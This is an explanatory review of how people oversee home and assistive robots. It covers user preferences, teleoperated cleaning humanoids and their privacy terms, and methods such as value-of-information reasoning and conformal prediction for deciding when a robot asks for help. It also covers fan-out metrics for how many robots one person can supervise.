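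Trust also made a difference. Where participants' written explanations expressed trust in the third party, the model adds 1.250 points. This brings a trusted operator to 2.6, about level with the robot the user taught herself. Yang and colleagues doubt that many people would trust an operator that fully with every household chore.

### Preferences by task

In the second half of the survey, participants ranked the four robots for a series of chores. The researchers analysed six of the chores and dropped two that had confused people. Participants generally wanted to be more involved in riskier chores, and they wanted more involvement when a robot helped than when a person did.

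Watering plants and fetching the mail counted as low-risk tasks. Among participants who mentioned the low risk, more than 90 per cent ranked one of the two autonomous robots first. The robots that someone had to drive were most often ranked last. More than a third of participants raised concerns about security or trust, such as an operator reading the address on a parcel. One would not let a stranger water the plants "unless they too happened to be a plant person". Others worried about wasting a professional's time on such trivial tasks.

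Preferences shifted when the chore involved a loved one. For feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother, participants most often wanted to operate the robot themselves, but they were split on their second choice. Some preferred a paid operator because they wanted a person controlling the robot, much as they might hire a pet sitter. But 43 per cent preferred the robot they had taught, as did everyone who said they distrusted third parties. This group was only about a fifth of the sample, or roughly four people.

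The two chores with serious health risks were preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching the participant's own prescribed medicine after surgery. For these, participants overwhelmingly chose to drive the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. This is odd for the medicine chore, because someone just out of surgery may not be well enough to steer a robot through a kitchen. Some participants ranked the user-driven robot lower because they doubted their own skill, and more might have done so if the survey had made them steer a robot with a real joystick.

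The sample limits what the survey can show about care. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, nearly all had been to college, and they had little everyday experience with robots. They answered a half-hour questionnaire about robots they never touched. The survey is good evidence that young, educated people dislike the idea of a stranger driving a robot around their home, but much weaker evidence of what an 80-year-old would choose after living with a robot for a month.

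### People who depend on the robot

Robot-assisted feeding is a harder test, because a person who cannot lift a fork has equally strong reasons to want help and to want a say in it. A feeding robot has to pick up a bite of food, decide when to bring it to the mouth, and transfer it. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) asked people with mobility impairments which decisions in this process they would leave to the robot, given the risk of errors.

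Participants showed no preference for a partly autonomous robot over one with low autonomy, although the latter required more of them. They preferred to give orders by voice when eating alone but through a web page when eating with others, presumably because they did not want to interrupt the conversation. Those with milder impairments tended to expect better performance from the robot, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the views of healthy students to people who need the help.

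Trials outside the laboratory suggest why people still want control even when the robot works well. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that the team built with disabled people who served as "community researchers". Five users with motor impairments and one of the community researchers ate meals of their choice with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One community researcher then ate ten meals with it at home over five days.

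Situations the designers had not planned for kept arising, so the team let users adjust the robot and change how much it did by itself. Users could then often get past a problem on their own. Contrary to the usual argument about disability and autonomy, people who depend on a robot may need more ways to intervene than others do, because they can't get up and finish the job by hand. But the home trial involved one person who had helped design the system, and a newcomer might find the same options bewildering.

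Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, has tried a more direct form of control. In *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), he wore a motion sensor on his head and used it to control a mobile robot and its arm in his own house over seven days. The study also tested shared control that helped with the driving. Evans has taken part in many robotics studies, so his skill is unusual. Still, his week with the robot shows that someone who cannot steer with a joystick may be able to steer with a different interface, and can then choose autonomy instead of needing it.

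In Yang and colleagues' reading of the research on feeding robots and on robots that guide blind travellers, users of both disliked full autonomy. They wanted control at particular points of the robot's path, but did not want to steer every movement. A person being fed, for example, may care a lot about which bite comes next and when, but not at all about how the robot's arm bends to deliver it.

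In a home with several robots, a person or a robot has to divide up the work. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explored this by having people act out such a household in virtual reality, playing both the humans and the robots and communicating only in ordinary language. The researchers distinguish between human-led and robot-led arrangements. A human leader has full control but must keep giving instructions. A robot leader may be more efficient, but people can lose trust in it when they do not understand its decisions, so they need to be able to intervene.

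Under what the researchers call adaptive dominance, who takes the lead depends on the task. The robots might agree among themselves who vacuums which room, but let the resident decide what happens to the letters on her desk. Residents could then choose how much autonomy to allow for each sub-task, though this would take more discussion. The study assumes robots that perceive and converse as well as people do, so its role-players could explore what people might want from robots that understand them, which is different from what they would tolerate from the robots now on sale.

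### A cleaner with a remote driver

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began offering the third-party arrangement to the public in late July 2026. Its staff bring a humanoid to the customer's home, where it vacuums, wipes counters and takes out the rubbish while an operator elsewhere watches through its cameras. The service first cost $30 an hour. By November, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a weekly visit by two robots cost $60 and a single visit $100, and the company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings.

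How much the operator does seems to depend on the chore. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026), Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, said that a human and an AI control each robot jointly. He told CBS News, for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise the AI, mostly decide where the robot should vacuum, and step in when it gets stuck. His co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl later said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. For making beds and folding laundry, the robot copies a pilot's movements. A customer's robot may thus be teleoperated for one chore and largely autonomous for another within the same hour, without the customer being able to tell which.

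Under Tau's terms, as described in The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), anyone present has the right to end the visit at any point, though the customer loses the fee unless Tau chooses to refund it. Stopping the robot itself is less straightforward. Koch told CBS News that the technician can put it into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. But Tau has disabled the microphones for privacy, so the operator can talk to the resident through a speaker but cannot hear her, even if she shouts "stop".

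That matters because a humanoid is heavy. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, warned in the same report that such a robot can fall and then thrash as it tries to get up, and he would not want one near a child. Koch answered that the technicians watch to keep people and robots apart. But the resident is closer to the robot than the technicians are, and would probably be the first to notice a toddler coming through the door.

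The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in when booking, and she can declare any other room, area or object off limits. KTVU reports that Tau passes these instructions to the robot's human operator before the visit, so the limits depend on that person following them. Tau itself bars its robots from handling medication or cash, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, so customers can't book the errand that Yang's participants most wanted to control.

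The resident can't refuse to be watched. Cameras on the head and both wrists record the whole visit, and Tau makes recording a condition of the service because it uses the footage as training data. Tau doesn't blur faces. Supervisors, support staff, engineers and contractors may have access to the video, as well as the operator. Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion, and even then Tau cannot remove what a model has already learned from it.

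Tau promises not to use facial recognition or sell personal data, and its operators are background-checked employees who work at its own facility. The Gadgeteer reports that stored video, unlike the live feed, can be viewed from outside that facility. An adult has to stay at home throughout the visit, so someone is there to object, but this removes part of the convenience people want from a cleaner.

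If a robot loses its remote operator, the customer can be left with a stranded machine. When a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a visit without at first mentioning being a journalist, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. Tau waived the fee. A second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Officials have barely begun to collect such information. KQED reports on a county resolution in California that would create permits for humanoids, partly to help the authorities track their spread and assess the risks.

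### A humanoid that stays

Tau's robot leaves after the visit, but NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X that costs about $20,000, is meant to live in its owner's home, so who can see through its cameras is a constant concern. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries. Most of what follows is therefore what 1X has promised, with little experience from customers' homes to check it against.

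1X says that NEO arrives with basic autonomy and will learn more over time. The owner can schedule an "Expert", a company employee, to guide the robot remotely through a chore it does not know. Merritt (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test by the Wall Street Journal. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has acknowledged that remote operators will do most of the work in the early stage.

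In principle, the owner has considerably more power over the operator than a Tau customer does. According to The Jerusalem Post, an app lets her decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks, and nobody can take control without her approval. She can also have people blurred in the operator's view and mark zones where the robot may not go. By contrast, the operator of the robot in Yang's survey could log in whenever the robot was switched on. People who disliked that robot might accept this one, though nobody has yet asked them to compare the two.

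However, an owner who never approves a session with a remote operator gets only the chores that NEO can do alone, and in the Journal's test there were none. Her consent is real, but for now refusing may leave her with an expensive robot that opens the door and turns off the lights. Her consent also doesn't cover visitors, who have to rely on the blurring and on a light on the robot's head that signals a remote session.

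Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues found that people prefer operators to see filtered video, but blurring can make some chores harder. An operator can use a blurred picture to pick up a towel but may need a sharp one to tell two food labels apart. More delicate chores require the operator to see more, and with medicines or letters, the detail needed for the job is what the resident might want to hide.

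1X's statements about data are hard to reconcile. Gizmodo quotes Børnich describing the sharing of home data as a "social contract" that buyers accept, because 1X cannot improve the product without it. But under the company's FAQ, as quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. Perhaps 1X hopes buyers will share their data but will enforce the policy in the FAQ. A buyer would want the opt-out written into the contract and a clear answer on whether it covers recordings of operator sessions.

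NEO also offers a version of end-user programming. Its owners can demonstrate tasks with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. If this works, an owner could teach the robot to fold towels her way without ever letting an operator in. It would suit the fit young people in Yang's sample better than someone with a tremor, who would need a relative to give the demonstration and would then have a robot that does the task the relative's way.

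### A humanoid with no driver at all

A research system from Stanford shows how a home robot might work without a human operator. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let GPT Astra, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, direct a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. Humanoids commonly have a specially trained model between the model that reasons and the controller that moves the body, but HomeBody has no such intermediate model. GPT Astra calls on a small library of skills, such as walking to a place, grasping an object or opening a drawer, and receives the result of each before choosing the next.

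The robot first explores the room, with Astra picking the viewpoints. Astra uses the video, depth images and laser scans to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen, which helps it reason about things that are out of sight. In one demonstration, a person says they have forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to get it and to throw out a bad carton on the way. The robot, which was not trained on that kitchen, uses saved images to work out which drawer holds the medicine, opens it, hands the medicine over and discards the carton.

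Yang's participants ranked full autonomy last for an errand much like this one. The request did not specify which medicine, but the drawer held only one. In a flat where blood pressure tablets are kept beside sleeping pills, a robot that guessed could be dangerous. In the other demonstration, the robot was asked to throw away cartons that had gone bad. A resident might gladly leave the walking and grasping to the model but want to confirm what goes in the bin, just as users of feeding robots wanted to choose the bite.

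HomeBody removes the stranger at the controls, who was the most intrusive part of Tau's service. But another company makes the model that decides what the robot does, and if the model runs on that company's servers, pictures of the kitchen have to leave the house. The three-dimensional copy of the home would make it easy to draw a boundary around the bedroom, provided that someone builds this in and the robot has not already scanned the bedroom to make the copy. With no technician to make the robot lie down, the resident also has more responsibility for stopping it, and she would need a control within reach that halts it without letting it fall on her.

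## When should a robot stop and ask a person?

A robot that works without a driver still needs a person to make some decisions, such as which of two boxes holds the morning tablets. Asking puts a human in the loop for that decision. It takes the person's time and attention, but a wrong guess may lead to a second trip to the kitchen, a broken cup or a poisoning.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

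Suppose the robot's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong action costs *L*, and a question costs *c*. If the answer always settles the matter, the robot should ask when

pL > c

Suppose asking a woman a question causes a loss of 1 unit, because it bothers her. The robot is 70 per cent sure which cardigan she wants, and bringing the wrong one causes a loss of 2 units for the second trip. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units, which is less than the loss from asking, so the robot should bring the cardigan it thinks she wants. It is 98 per cent sure which tablets to bring, but the wrong ones could cause a loss of 500 units. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.02 × 500 = 10 units, so it should ask, even though it is surer about the tablets than about the cardigan.

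*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) generalises this rule for assistants based on language models. The program, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better its action would be after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the effort of reading the question and replying. It therefore doesn't ask when the answer wouldn't change its action, even if it is still unsure what the user wants, whereas a simpler program might keep asking until it was nearly certain. For example, the robot doesn't need to know the woman's favourite mug if only one is clean.

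The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as a program that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. The users were simulated too, so the test gives little evidence of how real people would feel about being asked.

Asking matters less when a person can easily correct a mistake. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions once users could correct its answers. Similarly, a robot has less need to ask about the cardigan, which can go back in the wardrobe, than about a tablet, which can't be taken back once the woman has swallowed it. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh these consequences well. When allowed to reason for longer, they asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra reasoning to polish their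 answers. These were mostly small models, but the finding is a reason for caution about robots such as HomeBody that leave such decisions to a general-purpose model.

### What a question costs

The value of *c* depends on the person and on what else they are doing. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) measured it for robots that feed people in *To Ask or Not To Ask*. In an online study, 106 people answered a simulated robot's questions, in some rounds while also adding numbers or transcribing a video. The questions ranged from choosing a food's name from a list to explaining why the robot had failed to pick up a bite. The 14 participants with mobility limitations and the three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations reported a slightly higher workload than the others, 0.40 compared with 0.36, a statistically significant difference.

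The team used these ratings to predict the workload of the next question. Their robot compares a pessimistic estimate for its best way of picking up a food with an optimistic estimate for the second best. Suppose it estimates that spearing a slice of banana from above succeeds 70 per cent of the time, give or take 20 points, and spearing it at an angle 60 per cent, give or take 30. Spearing from above could succeed as little as 50 per cent of the time and spearing at an angle as much as 90 per cent, a gap of 40 points. The robot asks a person when this gap exceeds the predicted workload multiplied by a weight. As its estimates become more precise with experience, the gap shrinks and the robot has less reason to ask.

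Nineteen people, one of them with multiple sclerosis, tried the robot on banana, carrot and melon. Its success rate was 26 per cent higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it added 47 per cent less to their workload than one that always asked. In simulations, the robot's average success score was 0.67 with a workload model based on people without limitations. With the model based on people with limitations, it asked less and scored 0.34, only slightly above the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. Asking disabled people fewer questions could therefore leave them with a robot that keeps dropping their food. They may well prefer to decide for themselves how much weight the robot gives to success and to workload.

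A robot that never asks can be tiring too, because someone has to keep watching it. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked pictures of objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one the robot sent no alerts, and in another it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert when it had hardly moved for 12 seconds. In a third it used a policy trained on earlier missions to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to be useful.

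Participants rated their workload at 52 out of 100 without alerts, 44 with the fixed rules and 39 with the learned policy. The learned policy sent 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rules, and the robot explored 678 square metres instead of 596. Participants didn't trust the robot more with the learned policy, perhaps because a fixed rule such as "it has stopped" is easier to understand.

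People may also refuse to help. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that keeps estimating how likely its partner is to agree to help. In one session, two refusals in a row cut the estimate to 5 per cent. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 per cent. The robot asks too often if its estimate is too high and attempts jobs it does badly if the estimate is too low.

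### Unclear orders and tasks beyond the robot

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) defines an instruction as ambiguous if at least one step of the plan leaves several choices open and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. The dataset pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks with clear versions. If a glass mug and a ceramic mug are on the counter, "pour the coffee into a mug" is ambiguous, and specifying "a ceramic mug" makes it clear.

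Ivanova and colleagues expect a good robot to ask about an ambiguity whenever the choice depends on personal preference, but not to ask whether it should wash vegetables for a salad, because people generally take that for granted. The researchers are more tolerant of obvious questions about safety, where a wrong choice does more damage.

A robot can also understand an order and be unable to carry it out. If its gripper can't turn the childproof cap on a medicine bottle, the robot needs someone to open the bottle or take over the arm, and asking "Which bottle?" won't help. A robot that can't distinguish this problem from an unclear order may ask for clarification, get a correct answer and still fail at the task.

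### Conformal prediction

A robot that plans with a language model can read the probability the model gives each option, but the model is often overconfident. Options it rates at 0.9 might be right only six times in ten. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses these probabilities to produce a list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with language models. The model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. If the order is "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, A might be to put in the plastic one and B to put in the metal one, which could start a fire.

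The designers first need a calibration set, a collection of *N* example cases in which a person has marked the correct option. They also choose ε, the error rate they will tolerate. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score each calibration case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂.
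3. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and ε is 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives three boxes probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the robot keeps the first two and asks the woman which one she wants. If the probabilities were 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it would fetch the first box without asking.

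If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked. In 18 of those places the score is no higher than q̂, so the robot keeps the correct option on its list at least 90 per cent of the time.

This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the lists get longer. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the plans still met the 85 per cent target, but the robot would have needed help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67 per cent.

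To turn this into a guarantee about finished tasks, Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out any step it chooses and that the person answers correctly, which people on standby do not always do. For chores with several steps, they score each calibration sequence by the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability.

In 50 trials, a robot arm that could ask for help sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, knowing only some of them. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time, against a target of 75 per cent, while a robot that never asked succeeded 38 per cent of the time. But the robot that could ask did so at 58 per cent of the steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of the trials. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities needed help in every trial.

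### A question or a takeover

KnowNo deals with ambiguous orders but assumes the robot has the physical skill to carry them out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering. The robot's control program proposes ten possible movements, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes these outcomes in words and compares them with the order. The options it chooses from always include "none of the above".

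Conformal prediction then shortens the list of possible movements. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over with a hand controller and later learns from the correction.

The researchers also made the model less overconfident before calibration. Suppose the order is "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side" and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model tends to choose one of them. Yuan and colleagues instead have it first list the order's possible meanings and how likely each one is. If it gives a 10 per cent chance that the user is left-handed, the option "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.1.

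They calibrated the system on 80 cases and tested it on 40, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85 per cent. In one task, a robot arm had to put a cup into one of two bins. The 20 ambiguous trials ended as follows:

| System | Succeeded | Acted wrongly | Rightly asked for help | Asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without calibration | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| New method | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
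| New method after learning from takeovers | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration cut the number of wrong actions from eight to two. After learning, the robot succeeded more often, but it acted wrongly in four trials without asking for help. With only 20 trials, this may be chance. It is still a reason to recheck a robot's judgement whenever its skills change, and the researchers did recalibrate after training.

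In the cup task, people had to intervene in about 6 per cent of the robot's steps. The rate was 10 per cent with the human-gated method, in which a person watches and takes over at will, and 16 per cent with a method that calls for help when several copies of the control program disagree. But the researchers counted each question as one step of intervention, no matter how long the person took to read and answer it. The figures are therefore a better measure of how much steering the method saves than of how much attention it needs.

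### Signs of trouble in the movement itself

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements. These robots have no short list of options to calibrate, and their errors often build up gradually, as when the gripper drifts away from a carrot. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) looks for warning signs in the model's tokens, the small units of output that together encode a movement. The model picks each token from many candidates, and *INSIGHT* measures the uncertainty of each pick in four ways, including how widely the probability is spread over the candidates. A small neural network then uses the whole series of measurements to predict whether the robot needs help.

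To train INSIGHT, an expert reviewed recordings of a robot in a toy kitchen and marked every step that did not advance the task. On 160 attempts at tasks such as lifting a carrot, INSIGHT classified 89 per cent of the steps correctly, compared with 48 per cent for a conformal method that reduced each step's uncertainty to one number.

The conformal method did, however, roughly meet its target of missing no more than 20 per cent of the steps that needed help. It caught 82 per cent of them, and INSIGHT caught 78 per cent. But about two thirds of its requests for help were false alarms, compared with a fifth of INSIGHT's. The result is stronger evidence against reducing all the uncertainty to one number than against conformal prediction itself.

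INSIGHT's advantage shrank when the researchers moved the objects or brought in unfamiliar ones. Over 469 such attempts, its accuracy fell to 69 per cent, and it caught only 43 per cent of the steps that needed help. The conformal method was right about half the time but caught 75 per cent of those steps. It might therefore be the better choice near a hot stove, even though it raises more false alarms.

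### The guarantee in a new home

Conformal prediction guarantees an average over cases, which can hide a dangerous weakness in one kind of case. Suppose that 90 of a robot's 100 errands involve cups and clothes and ten involve medicine. If it keeps the right option in 98 per cent of the everyday errands and only 18 per cent of the medicine errands, its overall rate is still 90 per cent.

The promised rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a designer has only one set, which may give a lower rate. By the formula Ren and colleagues use, about one in a hundred sets of 19 cases would give the robot a true rate of roughly 70 per cent or less instead of 90. With 400 cases, about one set in a hundred would give about 86 per cent or less. KnowNo's designers therefore used 400 cases and set a stricter threshold, so that 99 per cent of calibration sets would meet the target.

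More calibration cases do not help if they differ from the cases the robot will meet. The argument about ranks holds only if the new case resembles the old ones, and in the woman's kitchen, her pharmacy's labels and her way of phrasing requests may differ from those in the kitchens where the maker calibrated the robot.

When a simulated robot follows directions through a building, one wrong turn changes everything it sees afterwards, so a guarantee for single steps gives little assurance about the whole route. If a robot had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping the right option at each step, it would keep it at all ten steps of a route only 35 per cent of the time. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) therefore calibrate on complete routes and score each by its worst step after adjusting for the model's confidence.

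When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, their method's lists included the right option at every step on almost exactly the target share of routes. When they calibrated it in buildings that the navigation programs had been trained on and tested it in new ones, it missed the target for whole routes in five of six conditions. It still met the easier target for the average share of steps, but with much longer lists. For one program with a 90 per cent target, the average list grew from 2.6 options to 6.7.

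The researchers then let that program ask for help whenever its list exceeded a certain length. A lower limit meant more questions:

| Share of steps at which it asked | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

The last gain, of less than eight points, required more than doubling the number of questions. The helper was a simulator that knew the whole map and never made a mistake, so a real person would probably help less.

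### Asking too often

Robots that use conformal methods ask too many questions mainly because their lists of options are long. In the example with 19 cases, suppose the model had been confidently wrong several times, so that the 18th score was 0.95 instead of 0.7. The robot would then keep every option with a probability of at least 0.05. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it could act without asking before, but now it would keep all three boxes on the list. The guarantee would still hold, but the woman would have to answer a question about a box to which the robot had already given a probability of 0.80. The burden grows if one person answers for several robots at once.

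Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two related methods on their kitchen tasks, and all three did poorly at telling ambiguous orders from clear ones. They concluded that a language model's probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all now far behind the best, so the error rates are out of date. But a more capable model will not necessarily ask better questions unless its probabilities also reflect its uncertainty.

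One fix is to have the model reason about the ambiguity before it gives its probabilities, as Yuan and colleagues do with the user's possible meanings. The robot planner in *Introspective Planning* (2024) takes a similar approach. At the same target success rates, it asked needless questions much less often than KnowNo and was less likely to act when it should have asked. This approach assumes that the model can generate the right meaning as one of the possibilities.

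Another fix is to recalibrate the robot in the new home. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot that collects calibration cases from the user, who tells it what she meant each time. Their 400 cases took between an hour and a half and four hours to label, which is a lot of work to ask of a user. The new calibration also remains valid only while her home and habits stay much the same.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) generate the new cases artificially. Their robot measures something about its surroundings, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic data for that level, which the robot uses to recalibrate. The method kept robots safe in a simulator under several kinds of change. It assumes that a measurable quantity captures the change and that the synthetic data are realistic. The first assumption holds for a change in the number of people in a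 room, which a robot can count, but not for a pharmacy's redesign of its boxes, which no single number can describe.

A robot can also stop when its situation looks unusual, without working out what the user wants. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) compares the model's internal state with its states during normal work, and the robot can pause if they differ too much. This gives useful warnings in practice, but the researchers claim no formal guarantee when conditions differ from those used for calibration.

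None of these repairs takes account of how much harm a particular mistake would do. KnowNo applies the same ε to cardigans and tablets, whereas the expected-cost rule treats them very differently. A maker could calibrate medicine errands separately and require 99 per cent, but this takes more data. With 19 cases and ε = 0.01, the threshold would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. It needs at least 99 labelled medicine errands before it can act without asking, which means about seven weeks of questions for a woman who takes tablets twice a day.

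## How many robots can one person oversee?

The number of robots one person can oversee depends mainly on how long each robot works without help and how long the person takes to help it. The woman in the flat can answer a robot's question in a few seconds, but such questions become a staffing problem for a firm where one small team answers hundreds of robots. Roboticists have a simple formula for the number, but it leaves out several things that matter in a busy street or hospital.

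### Neglect time and fan-out

A robot's performance tends to fall the longer nobody attends to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set a minimum acceptable level of performance and define neglect time as how long an unattended robot stays above it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot before leaving it alone again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once:

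fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a hospital's delivery robots each work for 10 minutes before they need help, and helping one takes 30 seconds. While the first robot works, the operator can help 20 others and be back in time for the first. Fan-out is therefore 600/30 + 1 = 21. Each robot takes up 30 seconds in every 10.5 minutes, or just under 5 per cent of the operator's attention.

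A robot that someone steers directly has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one. This applies to a humanoid that a Tau operator pilots through the laundry. The four-legged robot that learned when to ask for help still sent 10.7 alerts in ten minutes. If each took 15 seconds to handle, one person could manage three or four such robots.

Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, so it stops sooner where there are more obstacles. By the same logic, a neglect time measured in an empty hospital corridor at night will be too long for visiting hours.

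Designers can raise fan-out without getting more done. If the hospital halves its robots' speed, each may go 20 minutes between problems, and fan-out rises to 41. But 41 robots at half speed do about as much work as 20 or 21 at full speed.

Neglect time proved hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood at first put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it made progress. This consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. People redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, and they often gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it to handle small problems.

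Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command. Fan-out is then activity time divided by interaction time. This version also explains the "+ 1" in the formula, which counts the robot that the operator is helping. In the hospital example, 21 robots are active if that robot keeps working while being helped, and 20 if it has to stand still.

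### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that requests for help are independent, that switching between robots takes no time or effort, and that waiting does no harm. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the formula also leaves out false alarms.

Switching between robots takes time because the operator has to notice which robot needs attention and recall what it was doing before working out a solution and giving the command. Olsen and Wood expected the noticing and recalling to take longer as the fleet grows. Suppose each interaction takes 30 seconds plus 1.5 seconds for every robot in the fleet. With 13 robots, an interaction takes 49.5 seconds, and the formula gives a fan-out of about 13, down from 21 without the added time per robot.

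Requests for help arrive at irregular intervals even when they are independent. If the 21 robots' working times and the operator's interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 95 seconds for 30 seconds of help. The model assumes exponentially distributed times, which vary a great deal. The operator is still idle about 13 per cent of the time, because sometimes all the robots are working and at other times several need help at once. A broken lift would be much worse, since it could stop most of the fleet within minutes.

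Whether a 95-second wait matters depends on where the robot has stopped. A robot carrying clean sheets can wait much longer than that in an alcove, but not while blocking the doors of an operating theatre.

### Software that directs attention

Operators with many robots may spend much of their time deciding which one to help, so researchers have tried to automate that choice. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained a program on the choices people make when they have few enough robots to watch them all. The program gives each robot a score φ for how useful it would be to take control of it, and assumes that a person chooses robot *i* with probability

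P(i) = e^φ(i) / Σ e^φ(j)

where the sum runs over all the robots. If three robots score 2, 1 and 0, the person chooses them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. The program adjusts its scores until they fit the person's choices, and then applies them to a larger fleet.

One program treats an operator's choice of which robot to help as a comparison between robots. A robot left alone may still need help, just less urgently than another. In simulations, the program's choice of robot matched the simulated user's true preferences 79 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a simpler program that assumed every neglected robot needed no help.

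Twelve people, with an average age of 21, then tried the system in a video game where robots had to cross three rooms full of hazards. Each person first managed four robots to train the program, then managed 12 with and without its help. The human-robot teams scored significantly better when the program chose which robot the person controlled. Participants also found the task easier with the program, rating it 4.50 out of 7, compared with 2.92 without it.

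The program chose which robot each person controlled and switched them to a new one at fixed intervals. In a pilot version it only highlighted the robot it recommended, but people found this confusing and preferred the automatic switch. An operator in this arrangement has full control of one robot but very little say over which one, so a robot that the program ranks too low may get no human attention.

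When there are several operators, the software has to decide which robots they should help. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that calculates how much an operator's time is worth to each robot in its current situation, then assigns the operators to the robots with the highest values. The calculation stays manageable for large fleets because it treats each robot separately, but this also means it assumes that one stuck robot doesn't hold up another.

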